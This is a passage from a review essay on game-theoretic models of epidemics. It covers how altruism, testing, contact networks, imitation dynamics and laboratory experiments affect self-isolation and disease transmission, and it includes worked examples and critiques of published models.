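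*Rather doomed than uncertain* (Matthies and Toxvaerd, 2022) shows that when infection is common, people who dislike risk more may expose themselves more. Precautions are burdensome and may still fail, whereas exposure at least leads to a certain result, so someone who mainly wants to escape uncertainty may prefer to get the infection over with. Matthies and Toxvaerd also ran a laboratory experiment, whose results were consistent with this. The effect gives a population trying to contain a disease one more reason to act while cases are few.

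*Self-isolation* (Baril-Tremblay, Marlats and Ménager, 2021) treats the tendency to have no symptoms as a fixed trait that people gradually discover in themselves. Someone who meets many people and never falls ill becomes more confident of being the symptom-free type and is tempted to go out more. In this model, it is never an equilibrium for everyone to isolate completely, because if everyone else stayed home, any one person could go out without risk.

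In the simulations by Baril-Tremblay and colleagues, people cut their contacts drastically when the epidemic is announced, and infections fall. They then go out more and more until each case infects about one other person, and transmission stays near that level until the vaccine arrives. This closely resembles the worse of the two equilibria that Lynch and colleagues find below σ*, in which people who feel healthy keep distancing slightly. Here self-interest is enough to sustain it because the disease remains common enough to be worth avoiding, but infections and deaths continue steadily in the meantime. Baril-Tremblay and colleagues chose the costs of isolation, illness and death so that this equilibrium would exist. If isolation is costly enough, nobody without symptoms isolates.

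The result also depends on what patients with symptoms do. Baril-Tremblay and colleagues assume that these patients isolate immediately, "either to protect others, or simply because she is too sick to go out". Toxvaerd assumes that people who know they are infected take no precautions. Lynch and colleagues derive the choice from the altruism weight, and both behaviors are possible outcomes in their model. The choice of assumption determines the result when people can take a test.

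### When testing helps

Lynch and colleagues suggest that testing, by identifying silent carriers, could lift σ above σ* for a disease whose symptoms alone would not. If half of all infections have symptoms and R0 is 3, tests would have to find a third of the silent carriers at the start of their infectious period, or two thirds if they find them only halfway through. Every carrier found, and everyone with symptoms, would then have to isolate completely.

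When people are fully selfish, testing can increase infections. Toxvaerd calculated what would happen if everyone who had never had symptoms took a test that is right 95% of the time. Under the paper's main assumptions, new infections rise immediately, whatever the stage of the epidemic. Carriers who test positive drop their precautions, and people who test negative become more careful, but not by enough to offset this. Toxvaerd cautions that the result describes the moment after the test, not the epidemic as a whole.

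The number of people who isolate after a positive result thus determines whether it reduces transmission. Suppose silent carriers have cut their activity to 0.8 because they fear infection. After a positive test, selfish carriers return to 1 and altruists drop to 0, so average activity falls below 0.8 if more than a fifth of carriers isolate. If the disease is rare and carriers were living normally, the selfish ones can't become more active, so every altruist who isolates reduces transmission.

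Governments can avoid relying on altruism by enforcing isolation. Zamboni (2025), in *The threat of asymptomatic carriers and the benefits of testing*, models a disease that gives no lasting immunity. Authorities regularly test all healthy people and isolate everyone who tests positive, which lowers the long-run level of infection. Catching more true cases always helps, but reducing false alarms can make things worse, because a false positive keeps a healthy person at home, where they can't catch the disease. When a disease is severe and spreads easily, selfish people go out so much more than is good for the population that isolating some of them by mistake can raise total welfare.

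Enforcing isolation can discourage testing when people are free to refuse the test. Hota, Maitra and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Mitigate Epidemic Risks*, point out that a person at little risk of severe illness may avoid testing because isolation would bring mental and financial stress. A selfish person gains nothing from a test that can only lead to confinement. They might take the test if the result had no consequences, since a positive result would free them from worry, but then it would not protect anyone else. Paying people for the time they spend in isolation gives them less reason to avoid the test, while still protecting others.

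In the model of Hota and colleagues, people choose each day between getting tested, seeking vaccination and seeing others. Making vaccination cheaper without increasing the supply can raise the peak of infections, because people try for a scarce vaccine instead of taking a test, so fewer carriers without symptoms isolate.

Altruists have a reason to take a test, but often a weak one. In the earlier example of a city that contains the disease, an infected person with χ = 0.01 has a net gain of 0.5 from isolating. A resident without symptoms gets this gain only if the test is positive. When 100 people in ten million are infected, the chance of that is about one in 100,000. With an infectious period of a week, the test is then worth about as much to the altruist as avoiding three seconds of full isolation. If the same person has just spent an evening with a known case and has a 10% chance of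 being infected, the test is worth as much as avoiding more than eight hours of isolation. While a disease is still rare, health authorities can expect altruistic people to get tested after a known contact, but hardly ever routinely, unless the tests take almost no time or trouble.

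## Simulation: contact networks, and populations that copy one another

The altruism thresholds described so far come from models in which anyone can meet anyone and people foresee the whole epidemic. Some simulations drop both assumptions. On contact networks, infected people with no foresight can end an outbreak if they care enough about the healthy contacts they might infect that day. People who copy one another, or who react only to how common the disease is, relax their precautions when infections fall, so the disease can return in waves.

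### A daily choice on a contact network

*Disease dynamics in a stochastic network game* (Eksin, Shamma and Weitz, 2017) simulates people who can infect only their own contacts. Each day everyone chooses an activity level a, from 0 for isolation to 1 for normal life, knowing which of their contacts are infected. If both people live normally, an infected person infects a healthy contact with probability β per day. Infected people recover with probability δ per day but gain no immunity.

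The payoff for the day depends on the person's own health:

healthy: a · (c0 − c1 × number of active infected contacts)

infected: a · (c0 − c2 × number of active healthy contacts)

The parameter c0 is the value of a normal social life, c1 is the fear of catching the disease, and c2 is empathy, the concern about infecting others. Because the payoff is proportional to a, the best choice of a is always 0 or 1. An infected person isolates when c2 times the number of active healthy contacts exceeds c0.

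Everyone's best choice depends on what their contacts do, so Eksin and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium each day, assuming that nobody considers future days. A computer first finds the people whose best choice is the same whatever others do, such as an infected person with too few healthy contacts to outweigh c0. Their choices may then determine the best choices of their contacts, and so on. If some people are still undecided at the end, there are two equilibria. In one, the undecided infected people isolate and the undecided healthy people go out. In the other, the undecided healthy people isolate and the undecided infected people go out.

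The smallest example is a star of four people, in which a sick person at the centre has three healthy contacts who do not meet each other. If c1 is below c0, one infected contact is not enough to keep the healthy people at home. The sick person then isolates if 3 · c2 exceeds c0, and otherwise goes out and can infect them. If fear is strong and empathy weak, the sick person goes out and the healthy people stay at home.

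When both fear and empathy are strong, either the sick person or the three healthy people may isolate. Both equilibria stop transmission. With c0 set at 1, the total payoff is 3 if the sick person stays at home and the others go out, but only 1 if the healthy people stay at home and the sick person goes out. In a star of 100 people, the totals would be 99 and 1.

These totals leave out the harm of being ill. In a run on the four-person star with weak empathy, three of the four people were infected by the third day, yet the total payoff on the second day was higher than in a run with strong empathy. The totals therefore measure how much social life an equilibrium preserves and cannot be compared with the total costs in Lynch and colleagues' model.

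### How much empathy ends an outbreak

Early in an outbreak, nearly all of an infected person's contacts are healthy. Someone with k contacts then isolates if k is greater than c0/c2, so empathy keeps the best-connected infected people at home first. This is useful in a scale-free network, where most people have few contacts and a few have very many. Eksin and colleagues calculated that if the first case is a random member of such a network, R0 is below 1 when:

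c2 > c0 / (e^(2δ/β) − 1)

A random first case probably has few contacts, but one of them may be highly connected, because highly connected people appear on many others' lists of contacts. A disease that seems harmless in the first case can therefore take off from the second. To allow for this, Eksin and colleagues also chose the first case with a probability proportional to their number of contacts. In a population of n people, the threshold is then about:

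c2 > c0 · β / (δ · ln n)

The table gives both thresholds for 100 people, with c0 = 1 and δ = 0.2, and the number of healthy contacts at which an infected person would isolate.

| β | c2 needed, random first case | Contacts at which they isolate | c2 needed, well-connected first case | Contacts at which they isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | More than 50 | 0.11 | 10 or more |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 7 or more | 0.22 | 5 or more |
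| 0.3 | 0.36 | 3 or more | 0.33 | 4 or more |

The first row shows how misleading a random first case can be. With c2 at 0.02, an infected person with 30 healthy contacts would still go out and infect about ten of them before recovering.

To test the thresholds, Eksin and colleagues built networks of 100 people by adding one person at a time, each more likely to connect to people who already had many contacts. They started with either one person or everyone infected. For each combination of c1 and c2, they ran the game for 200 days on 50 networks and recorded how often the disease disappeared. If nobody had reacted, all three diseases would have been at 2.65 to 8 times the level needed to persist.

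When empathy (c2) was above the threshold for a well-connected first case, the disease disappeared quickly at every level of fear tested. When c2 was below that threshold but above zero, the disease disappeared more often as fear increased. With no empathy, fear left the outbreak threshold the same as if nobody reacted. It still lowered the number of people infected at any one time, and strong fear sometimes eliminated the least infectious of the three diseases.

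Eksin and colleagues conclude that healthy people, however much they fear the disease, cannot be sure of eradicating it without the empathy of the infected. This is too strong, as their own star network shows. If c1 exceeds c0, one active infected contact is enough to keep a healthy person at home, so the disease cannot spread. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision Making* (2021), a review that works through the model, states this result for c1 between 0 and 1. With c0 = 1, that range excludes fear strong enough for a single infected contact to keep people at home.

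Within that range, empathy works better than fear for two reasons. First, an infected person who isolates blocks every transmission they could have caused, while a healthy person with one infected contact blocks only one by isolating. Second, infected people must become rare before the disease can disappear. When they are rare, few healthy people have an infected contact to fear, but each infected person is surrounded by healthy people they could infect.

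### Why c2 is not the altruism weight

The empathy constant c2 covers only the risk to direct contacts on the same day, while the altruism weight χ applies to all the harm that follows from going out, including later infections in the chain. Also, χ measures only concern, whereas a higher c2 relative to c0 can mean that people care more, that the disease is worse, or that isolating is less of a burden.

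The threshold of 0.11 for the ratio of c2 to c0 corresponds roughly to a χ of 0.04, about 4,000 times the lowest χc in Lynch and colleagues' model. This conversion assumes that isolating for an average infection of five days lowers a person's payoff by 1, or 0.2 per day, and that catching the disease lowers it by 5. At β = 0.1, going out for a day then does an expected harm of 0.5 to each active healthy contact, which an altruist counts as 0.5 · χ. The ratio of c2 to c0 is therefore 2.5 · χ, which reaches 0.11 when χ is about 0.04.

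The diseases differ too. Without immunity, an epidemic cannot end through herd immunity, and someone protected today may be infected next month. Eksin and colleagues show that modest concern for direct contacts can end an outbreak on a network, but because of these differences they do not test whether a χ of 0.00001 would be enough there.

### When the value of going out depends on who else is out

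In Eksin and colleagues' game, a normal day is worth c0 even if all of a person's contacts stay at home. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of successful disease control through voluntary quarantine dynamics on social networks*, instead let each active contact add a benefit b. An infected person subtracts r, their "social compassion", for every active contact who is healthy. While the disease is rare, almost all contacts are healthy, so the infected person isolates if r is greater than b. Having many contacts no longer makes isolation more attractive, because each one adds to both the benefit and the harm of going out.

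In one simulation, 1,000 people all had contact with each other, and r and b were both 0.1. About 82% of the population ended up in quarantine, yet infections fell by only 37%. Most healthy people were in quarantine, while infected people outside quarantine outnumbered those inside by 15 to 1. With more compassion this pattern reversed, and with enough of it the disease disappeared. Shi and colleagues report that their results also apply to grids, small-world networks and a real social network.

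However, the simulation's assumptions favour isolation by the infected. In the published algorithm, a healthy person's risk depends on how many infected contacts are out, but not on whether the healthy person is at home. Quarantine therefore protects other people but not the healthy person who enters it. This largely explains why 82% of people could stay at home with so little effect. It also means that the simulation cannot show how much healthy people's caution would achieve if staying at home protected them.

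### People who copy what seems to work

In the models above, people work out their own best choice. Amaral, de Oliveira and Javarone (2020), in *An epidemiological model with voluntary quarantine strategies governed by evolutionary game dynamics*, had people copy each other instead. Everyone either quarantines or lives normally. Quarantine has a fixed cost, and the perceived cost of living normally rises with the share of the population infected. When two people with different strategies meet, either may switch to the other's, with probability:

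1 / (1 + e^(−(the other's payoff − own payoff)/0.1))

A person has an 88% chance of copying someone who seems better off by 0.2 and a 12% chance of copying someone who seems worse off by 0.2, so people sometimes copy a mistake.

Amaral and colleagues used an SIR model that starts with 1% of people infected and half the population in quarantine. Quarantine costs 1, the perceived cost of the disease is 10, and a case among people living normally would infect ten others at first. The two strategies then look equally good when the share infected is:

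1 / (10 × 10) = 1%

When the infection level is above 1%, people copy those in quarantine and infections fall. When it drops below 1%, living normally seems better, so people copy those who have left quarantine and another wave starts. The waves come from people responding to the current level of infection, not from a schedule built into the equations. They continue, but each is smaller than the last as more people become immune.

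Healthy and infected people have the same payoffs in this model. An infected person therefore enters quarantine out of fear of catching a disease they already have, and leaves when the disease becomes rare. The waves come from general caution, and no one in the model isolates to protect others.

*To isolate or not to isolate*, first posted in September 2020, gives infected people a motive of their own, concern about deaths. If x is the share of people with symptoms who isolate, it changes at the rate:

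dx/dt = κ · x · (1 − x) · (daily deaths − ε)

Daily deaths are expressed as a share of the population, κ is the speed of social learning, and ε is the burden of isolating relative to the burden of infecting others. The product x · (1 − x) appears because copying requires both isolators and people who go out. If nobody isolates, x stays at zero however many people die, because there are no isolators to copy.

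Agusto, Erovenko and colleagues fitted the disease part of this model to cases in Arizona from January to July 2020, with an R0 of about 1.84, but chose the behavioural values themselves. At ε = 0.00001, isolation spreads only while more than one person in 100,000 dies each day, which is about 68 deaths a day in Arizona. At their higher value of 0.00008, the threshold is about 550 deaths a day.

Faster learning can prevent a second wave or contribute to repeated ones. In some simulations, raising κ from 20 to 650 prevented a second large wave because people isolated quickly after the first. When κ was 1,350 and healthy people were slow to support closures, infected people also stopped isolating as soon as deaths fell, and there were repeated waves of similar size. Those waves depended partly on patients breaking official quarantine, and waves of that size no longer occurred when Agusto and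 colleagues set the rate of violations to zero.

They also found a lower peak when only infected people changed their behaviour, by isolating, than when only healthy people did, by supporting the closure of schools and workplaces. Some of this difference may come from the model's assumptions that isolating patients infect nobody, and that closures cut transmission by 60% and cannot begin before day 30.

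### Abrupt switches, and isolation that fails

In *Phase Boundaries and Critical Transitions in Coupled Epidemic–Behavioral Systems*, Lee and Li (2025) placed 40,000 people on a grid where each can infect only four neighbours. The payoffs have the same form as Amaral and colleagues', but people compare the two strategies directly, using the share infected in the whole population, instead of copying neighbours. Lee and Li ran the model 30 times for each of 14,641 combinations of transmission, recovery, the perceived cost of infection and the cost of isolating.

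Small changes in these values often switched the population from almost no isolation to widespread isolation. In one series of runs, nearly everyone lived normally until the daily chance of infection between two active neighbours reached about 0.07. Above about 0.11, most people were healthy and isolating, and a more infectious disease infected fewer people. In another series, isolation collapsed when its cost passed about 10.

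The exact thresholds are doubtful because they do not fit the published payoffs. In the second series, the perceived cost of infection was 5 and the chance of infection 0.21. Even with the whole population infected, living normally would have a perceived cost of only 5 × 0.21, or about 1, so nobody should isolate at a cost of 4, let alone 10. The first series has the same problem. The abrupt switches may be real features of the program, but we can learn little from where they occur unless the simulations used payoffs other than the published ones.

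Lee and Li also describe a paradox in which nearly everyone isolates and nearly everyone stays infected. This happens because isolation is weak in that run. When two neighbours both isolate, one who is infected still has a 5% chance per time step of infecting the other, and the same chance of recovering, so an isolating person with four healthy neighbours can infect up to about four of them. R0 is about 12 by their formula, so containment would require cutting transmission to roughly a twelfth of its normal level, but isolation cuts it only to a third.

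### What survives without full rationality

Isolation reduces transmission by the same amount whether people choose it by calculating the benefit or by copying a neighbour. The outcome can also still change abruptly, since a small difference in empathy, compassion or cost can determine whether a disease persists.

Lasting suppression depends on what people respond to. In the games of Eksin and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, infected people count the healthy contacts they could infect. Their motive to isolate is strongest when cases are few, because almost all their contacts are then healthy. The altruists in Lynch and colleagues' model reach a similar result by looking far ahead, but people in these two games consider only the current day. In the two imitation models, people respond to infections or deaths that have already happened, so their motive fades as they suppress the disease.

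A habit of staying at home when ill would therefore contain a disease more reliably than a habit of becoming careful when the news is bad. But people might not learn the first habit by copying one another, because going out while ill seldom does visible harm and may well look like the more successful choice.

### Restricting the infected or the healthy

In *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, Liu and Dayanıklı compared official guidelines for infected and healthy people in a mean-field game. They simulated 80 days of an epidemic with an R0 of 2.8 and an available vaccine, starting with 1% of people infected. They varied each guideline from 30% to 90% of normal contacts.

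The size and timing of the peak depended mainly on the guideline for infected people. When that guideline was about 40% of normal, the outbreak was suppressed under almost any guideline for healthy people. When it was about 70%, healthy people also had to stay below about 60%. In a version with three income groups, based partly on a survey in Illinois, cutting the guideline for infected people from 90% to 60% suppressed the outbreak more effectively. Healthy people then socialised more, and nobody chose to be vaccinated.

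As in Lynch and colleagues' model, halving either group's contacts has the same immediate effect. The guideline for healthy people may matter less because they already cut their contacts below its limit when infection is common. The larger difference is that a rule for healthy people restricts 99 times as many people at the start, when one person in 100 is infected.

Infected people isolate in this model only because it penalizes them for departing from their guideline. Liu and Dayanıklı therefore show what this isolation could achieve if a government could penalize going out, but not why infected people would isolate without a penalty.

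## Theory: models in which altruism fails or increases transmission

Altruism gives people a reason to keep away from others, as in the models described so far, but also a reason to meet them, because people enjoy and need each other's company. Toxvaerd (2021), in *Contacts, Altruism and Competing Externalities*, shows that altruism can therefore lead to contacts that selfish people would refuse, and so increase transmission. In other models, altruism fails because well-meaning people cannot coordinate, or because they respond badly to each other's generosity.

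### A lift and a meal

Toxvaerd's model has two people, who each decide whether to take part in an activity. Neither knows for certain who is infected. Each tries to maximise:

own payoff + A × (the other person's payoff)

The weight A runs from 0 to 1 and works like χ, except that it applies to one particular person instead of every stranger in the population. Taking part is worth up to 1. If both people take part, each bears an expected loss of b × r, where r is the probability that the person bearing the loss is susceptible and the other is infected. The number b is the expected harm when a susceptible person meets an infected one, allowing for the chance of transmission. Toxvaerd assumes that b is greater than 1, so nobody would take part for their own sake if they were sure to face an infected person.

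A contact is incidental if people happen to be close together but gain nothing from it. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to use a lift, with b = 2, a risk of 0.4 for Ana and a risk of 0.2 for Ben. If they are selfish, both ride, because their expected losses of 0.8 and 0.4 are smaller than the benefit of 1. If Ana is altruistic, she also counts the harm she might do to Ben. He gets his ride whether she joins him or not, so she rides only if:

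2 × (0.4 + A × 0.2) ≤ 1

Once A exceeds 0.5, Ana lets Ben take the lift alone. Altruism therefore reduces contact and raises their combined payoff from 0.8 to 1. Once A exceeds 0.75, Ben would also wait if he expected Ana to ride, so there are two equilibria, one in which Ana rides alone and one in which Ben does.

Ana, who is more likely than Ben to be healthy, is the first to stay out. Even if Ben knew he was infected and Ana knew she was healthy, his riding and her staying out could still be an equilibrium, however altruistic they were. Ben's concern for Ana gives him a reason to wait only if he expects her to ride. Eksin and colleagues found the same two outcomes in their network game when fear and empathy were both strong.

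A contact is essential if the activity is worthless without the other person. Toxvaerd's examples include sex, lessons in a classroom and a waiter serving a customer. Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether to have a meal together, again with b = 2, but with a risk of 0.6 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. Ana's own payoff from the meal is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so if she is selfish she refuses. Ben's is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An altruistic Ana accepts if:

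−0.2 + A × 0.8 ≥ 0

She therefore accepts once A reaches 0.25, because Ben would enjoy the meal so much. Ben is willing at any A, so her altruism creates a contact with a 70% chance of bringing together one infected and one susceptible person.

These risks are far higher than most people face, but the thresholds depend only on b multiplied by each risk. They would be the same if b were 200 and the risks were a hundredth as large, at 0.6% for Ana and 0.1% for Ben at the meal.

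Altruism does not always change the outcome of an essential contact. If the meal is dangerous enough for Ana, she will refuse at any A up to 1, and Ben may also refuse out of concern for her. In another equilibrium, which Toxvaerd leaves aside, neither turns up because each expects the other to stay away.

In this model, the pair is better off despite the extra transmission, because Ana accepts only when Ben's gain is larger than her loss. Their combined payoff rises from 0 to 0.6. Toxvaerd concludes that people have too many incidental contacts and too few essential ones, and that policy should treat the two differently. The abstract of the 2024 published version states the same conclusions. The United Kingdom made such a distinction in the spring of 2020, when it kept schools open for the children of key workers because hospitals depended on those parents.

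### An older argument about HIV

The idea goes back to Philipson and Posner's *Private Choices and Public Health* (1993), an economic study of the AIDS epidemic. Toxvaerd quotes them as saying that an altruist would be less likely than an egoist to risk infecting a sexual partner, but might be more willing to have risky sex if the partner wanted it.

Their basic model has no altruism. Eskridge and Weimer (1994), in *The Economics Epidemic in an AIDS Perspective*, a critical review of the book, set it out as a transaction between two people. Each gets a benefit B from risky sex and loses C if infected. If P1 and P2 are the probabilities that the first and second partner already have HIV, the first partner's expected gain is:

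B − C × (1 − P1) × P2

The second partner's payoff is the same with P1 and P2 exchanged. Both payoffs must be positive, or one partner refuses. Both can be positive when the two people are very unlikely to be infected, and also when both probably are, since neither then has much left to lose. Toxvaerd's essential contact has the same structure, with the weight A added.

Toxvaerd objects to a definition used in HIV education, in which altruism means the responsibility of a person with HIV to avoid passing on the virus. This definition equates concern for other people with one action that may result from it. The same concern can also lead the healthy partner to accept a risk.

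Altruism may also affect whether people choose partners with the same infection status. If 10% of people are infected and partners meet at random, 18% of couples consist of one infected and one healthy person. If the partners of infected people are ten times as likely to be infected as the partners of healthy people, the share falls to about 9.5% by Toxvaerd's formula. In 1996 Dow and Philipson conjectured that altruism would strengthen this sorting, because people who thought they were infected would avoid those who probably were not. Toxvaerd replies that altruism also changes the choice of the healthier partner, who usually decides whether the meeting takes place, so the overall effect is unclear.

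Eskridge and Weimer doubt that such transactions describe most HIV infections. Many people did not know the risks, some partners lied about their status or their past, and some victims had no choice. They also describe wives who depend on or defer to their husbands and believe false assurances. In the meal example, Ana would also accept if she were afraid to refuse Ben, and her payoff would then be −0.2 with nothing to offset it. An observer who saw only that a reluctant person agreed to meet could not tell whether altruism was the reason.

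### The people who are not at the table

Ana and Ben consider only each other. If one infects the other at the meal, the newly infected person may infect others who had no say in the decision to meet. Lynch and colleagues note that Toxvaerd does not examine epidemics across a whole population.

Adding these later infections can reverse the result. The expected harm to Ana and Ben from the meal is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Suppose each infection leads to m further infections, each equally harmful, and Ana gives those people the same weight as Ben. She then accepts if:

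−0.2 + A × (0.8 − 1.4 × m) ≥ 0

If m is above about 0.43, she refuses even at A = 1. In an epidemic that is growing or holding steady, each case directly infects at least one other person. So altruism towards everyone would lead her to accept this contact only if most of those people were going to catch the disease anyway.

However, people usually care less about strangers than about a friend. If Ana gives Ben a weight of 0.5 and each stranger a weight of 0.01, she accepts unless one infection leads to more than 14 others. In the earlier city of ten million people, where infected people were isolating just enough to contain the disease, one extra case added about 224 infections, so she would refuse. If her weight for strangers were 0.0005, she would accept even there. That weight is still 50 times the lowest critical altruism Lynch and colleagues found.

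Concern for friends can therefore work against concern for the public. This challenges the optimistic result more seriously than the two-person model alone does, because the critical altruism is so small that someone who cares about strangers just enough to isolate could easily care a thousand times as much about a lonely friend.

### The missing benefit in the isolation model

In Lynch and colleagues' model, each person's loss from distancing depends only on their own activity, so an infected person who stays at home does not deprive anyone else of company. The model therefore has no essential contacts in Toxvaerd's sense.

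A rough calculation suggests that including the benefit of a person's company to others would hardly change the decision for most people who know they are infected. Suppose that the company a person gives others during one infectious period is worth as much in total as the company they receive, which is 1 in the model's units. This is probably an overestimate, since the others can often see somebody else instead. In the earlier example of the one-step rule, an infected person who went out did direct harm of 15. Subtracting the benefit of their company leaves 14, so the altruism needed rises only from 1/15 to 1/14. The benefit matters even less when the whole chain of infections is counted.

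The benefit of a person's company matters much more when that person feels healthy. If the probability that they are infected is P, the expected direct harm from their normal contacts is 15 × P, which is smaller than the benefit of their company when P is below about 7%. With the longer chains of infection in the contained city at χ = 0.01, where each infection did harm of about 47, the limit falls to about 0.7%. An altruist with no symptoms or known exposure will usually be below both limits, so altruism would encourage them to go out.

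If altruists also counted the company they were denying others, suppression could weaken when too few infected people know their status. In the earlier example, where only half of them do, one way to suppress the disease was for people without symptoms to give up about 18% of their contacts. Altruists would find this mild distancing harder to justify if they counted others' lost company. Lynch and colleagues did not calculate this case, and none of the variations that Schnyder and colleagues list in their reply to Sun includes a benefit from being visited.

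### A game about where to live

In Brown, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Altruism Cannot Overcome Congestion Effects in a Global Pandemic Game*, altruists fail in the opposite direction: they isolate too much. The players are a very large population. Each person chooses one of an unlimited number of equally large places to live and stays there throughout the epidemic. The disease spreads within each place as in an SIR model, and it spreads faster where more people live. Crowded places bring a higher risk of infection, and sparsely populated ones bring loneliness. If a share x of the population lives in a place, each resident bears a cost of:

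C/x + the probability of catching the disease there

C sets the cost of isolation, and an infection costs 1. A selfish person looks for the place where this sum is smallest.

An altruist instead considers how their choice changes the total cost to everyone. The x residents of a place each bear an isolation cost of C/x, so their combined cost is always C. Moving from one occupied place to another therefore doesn't change the total isolation cost if others remain in the first. Only the infection cost can change, so altruists avoid crowds.

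Brown and colleagues look for stable equilibria, in which a small group of people who changed strategy together would make themselves worse off. The table shows the results of their formulas for C = 0.1, R0 = 3 and one person in 1,000 infected at the start. Costs are averages per person.

| Places in use | Share eventually infected | Isolation cost | Total cost | Stable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
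| 1 | 94% | 0.1 | 1.04 | Selfish people |
| 2 | 58% | 0.2 | 0.78 | Selfish people |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.3 | 0.34 | Selfish people |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 0.40 | Altruists |
| 10 | 0.14% | 1 | 1.00 | Altruists |
| 100 | 0.10% | 10 | 10.00 | Altruists |

Selfish people may all stay in one place, where 94% of them catch the disease, because the first to leave would be alone. They never spread out too far. With four places in use, loneliness matters more to them than infection, so if a few people move to one place, others follow and another place empties.

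Altruists can get stuck spread across 100 places, or any larger number. Everyone would be better off if most of these places closed, but one person leaving does not close a place and only makes another slightly more crowded, and so slightly more dangerous. Each altruist correctly foresees this and stays where they are.

Brown and colleagues measure the damage by the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. They prove that for selfish people it is at most 3/C + R0, which is 33 here, although the actual ratio is about 3. For altruists it has no upper limit. In a similar model of road traffic, by contrast, every equilibrium is optimal when all drivers are altruistic.

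Brown and colleagues set an altruist's cost of being the first to move to an empty place at only C, or 0.1, which is hard to justify. By the model's own formula for isolation, somebody living alone in a population of a million would bear a cost of 100,000. This low cost is why altruists leave the best arrangement, with three places, to open a fourth. If they counted the full cost, three places would be stable for them too, and so would a single crowded one. But the equilibria with far too many places would remain, so the price of anarchy would still have no limit.

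The result has little bearing on self-isolation by the sick, because people choose where to live before anyone knows who will be infected and cannot react when they fall ill. Altruism does not increase transmission here either. With 100 places in use, almost nobody catches the disease except those infected at the start, and nearly all the harm comes from loneliness. The game does show that people who care fully about everyone may need somebody to coordinate them. An authority could solve the problem by naming three places for everyone to live in, though if it announced this to altruists under the published rules, some would leave to open a fourth. Alfaro and colleagues, in *Altruism, Social Interactions, and the Course of a Pandemic*, also find inefficiencies that remain under full altruism.

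### When some altruism is worse than none

Corts used a simple game to make two broader points in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006). Altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people do not have. Even without such problems, people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can have lower total welfare than selfish people.

The lift example illustrates the first point. Two selfish people both ride, for a combined payoff of 0.8. When A is above 0.75, each would rather wait if the other is going to ride. If both wait, the combined payoff is 0. They could avoid this by agreeing who goes first, but altruism alone does not determine who that should be.

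A student and a flatmate can illustrate the second point. The student is considering going to a party, where they would gain 2.5 from attending but would be sure to catch a disease. They would lose 5 from being ill alone, but only 1 if the flatmate nursed them. Nursing the student would give the flatmate an expected loss of 2 from the risk of infection. The flatmate decides whether to do so after the student falls ill.

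If both are selfish, the flatmate will not help. The student knows this and stays at home, so the total payoff is 0. Now suppose each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.6. The flatmate will help, because sparing the student a loss of 4 counts as 2.4, which is more than the flatmate's own loss of 2. The student can rely on this help, so the party is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 to them. Subtracting 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the flatmate's loss leaves 0.3, so the student goes, and the total payoff is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. If each cared about the other as much as about themselves, the flatmate would still help, but the student would count the full loss of 2 and stay at home.

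In this example, altruism does harm when A is between 0.5 and 0.75. The flatmate cares enough to protect the student from the results of going out, but the student does not care enough to avoid imposing on the flatmate. The same could happen in a family where one member takes risks because another will provide care.

### What decides whether altruism reduces contact

The lift and the meal are two ends of a range. Toxvaerd places bars and restaurants in between, since most people can enjoy a drink without a particular stranger being there but prefer a lively room. Let g be the part of the other person's benefit that depends on one's own presence, from 0 for the lift to 1 for the meal. If the other person is going anyway, altruism makes someone more willing to join them when:

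g > b × (the other person's risk)

Altruism encourages contact when the other person would gain more from the company than they would lose from the risk of infection. For a bar where b is 200 and g is 0.3, altruism encourages people to go as long as the risk of infecting the other person is below 0.15%.

The effect of altruism therefore depends heavily on whether people know who is infected. When someone who knows they are infected meets a healthy person, the other's risk is 1. Since b is above 1 and g is at most 1, the infected person's altruism always discourages this contact in Toxvaerd's model. A healthy friend's altruism still encourages it, but can persuade them to accept only if b is 2 or less. Toxvaerd's results and those of Lynch and colleagues can both be right because the extra contacts in Toxvaerd's model come mainly from people who are unsure of their status, while the isolation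 in Lynch and colleagues' model comes from people who know they are infected.

The flatmate is an exception because nursing is worth more to a sick person than ordinary company. Toxvaerd limits the benefit of an activity to 1, which excludes such cases. When a patient badly needs care, altruism can bring a healthy person into contact with someone they know is infected. The visit may well be worth the risk, but it means the disease can still spread in a household with strong altruists.

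The condition also leaves out everyone who might be infected later. Counting them gives altruists more reason to avoid contact. How much more depends on how long the chain of infection is and how much people care about strangers compared with friends. Altruism tends to increase isolation in a model that uses one weight for the whole population, as Lynch and colleagues' does, but tends to increase contact in a model that counts only the person being met.

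## Experiments: how people act when infection is a game for money

In models of isolation, people weigh their own losses against harm to others. Researchers can observe such choices in games where people play for money while a simulated disease spreads among them. Healthy players make great efforts to avoid infected ones. The games provide little evidence on whether infected players would give up money to protect others, but other experiments show that many people are reluctant to endanger a stranger for their own gain.

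### Healthy players cut ties with infected ones

Nunner, Buskens and colleagues (2023), in *Disease avoidance threatens social cohesion in a large-scale social networking experiment*, put 2,879 online players into networks of 60. Players could see who had ties with whom, and who was healthy, infected or recovered. In each round, the computer showed every player 12 others, about half of them existing contacts. Players could drop a tie on their own, but needed the other person's consent to form a new one.

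A player with six ties earned 100 points a round, and a player with more or fewer earned less. Players could earn up to 20 more points for the right degree of clustering, the extent to which their contacts had ties with each other. Some games rewarded high clustering, while others rewarded having contacts with no ties to each other. Each round, a healthy player had a 15% chance of catching the infection from each infected contact. An infected player lost 14 points a round for four rounds and then became immune.

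When the computer gave healthy players the chance to drop an infected contact, they did so 69% of the time, compared with 9% for a healthy contact and 4% for a recovered one. They also avoided healthy people who had infected contacts. Players had 7.4 contacts on average just before they became infected and 2.8 while they were infected. The disease typically infected two or three people, or 3% to 5% of a network, and hardly ever more than six.

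Stopping the disease in this way required no altruism. Unlike healthy people in the selfish models, these players could see who was infected, so they isolated the infected players by avoiding them. Outside the laboratory, people can do this only when an infection is visible.

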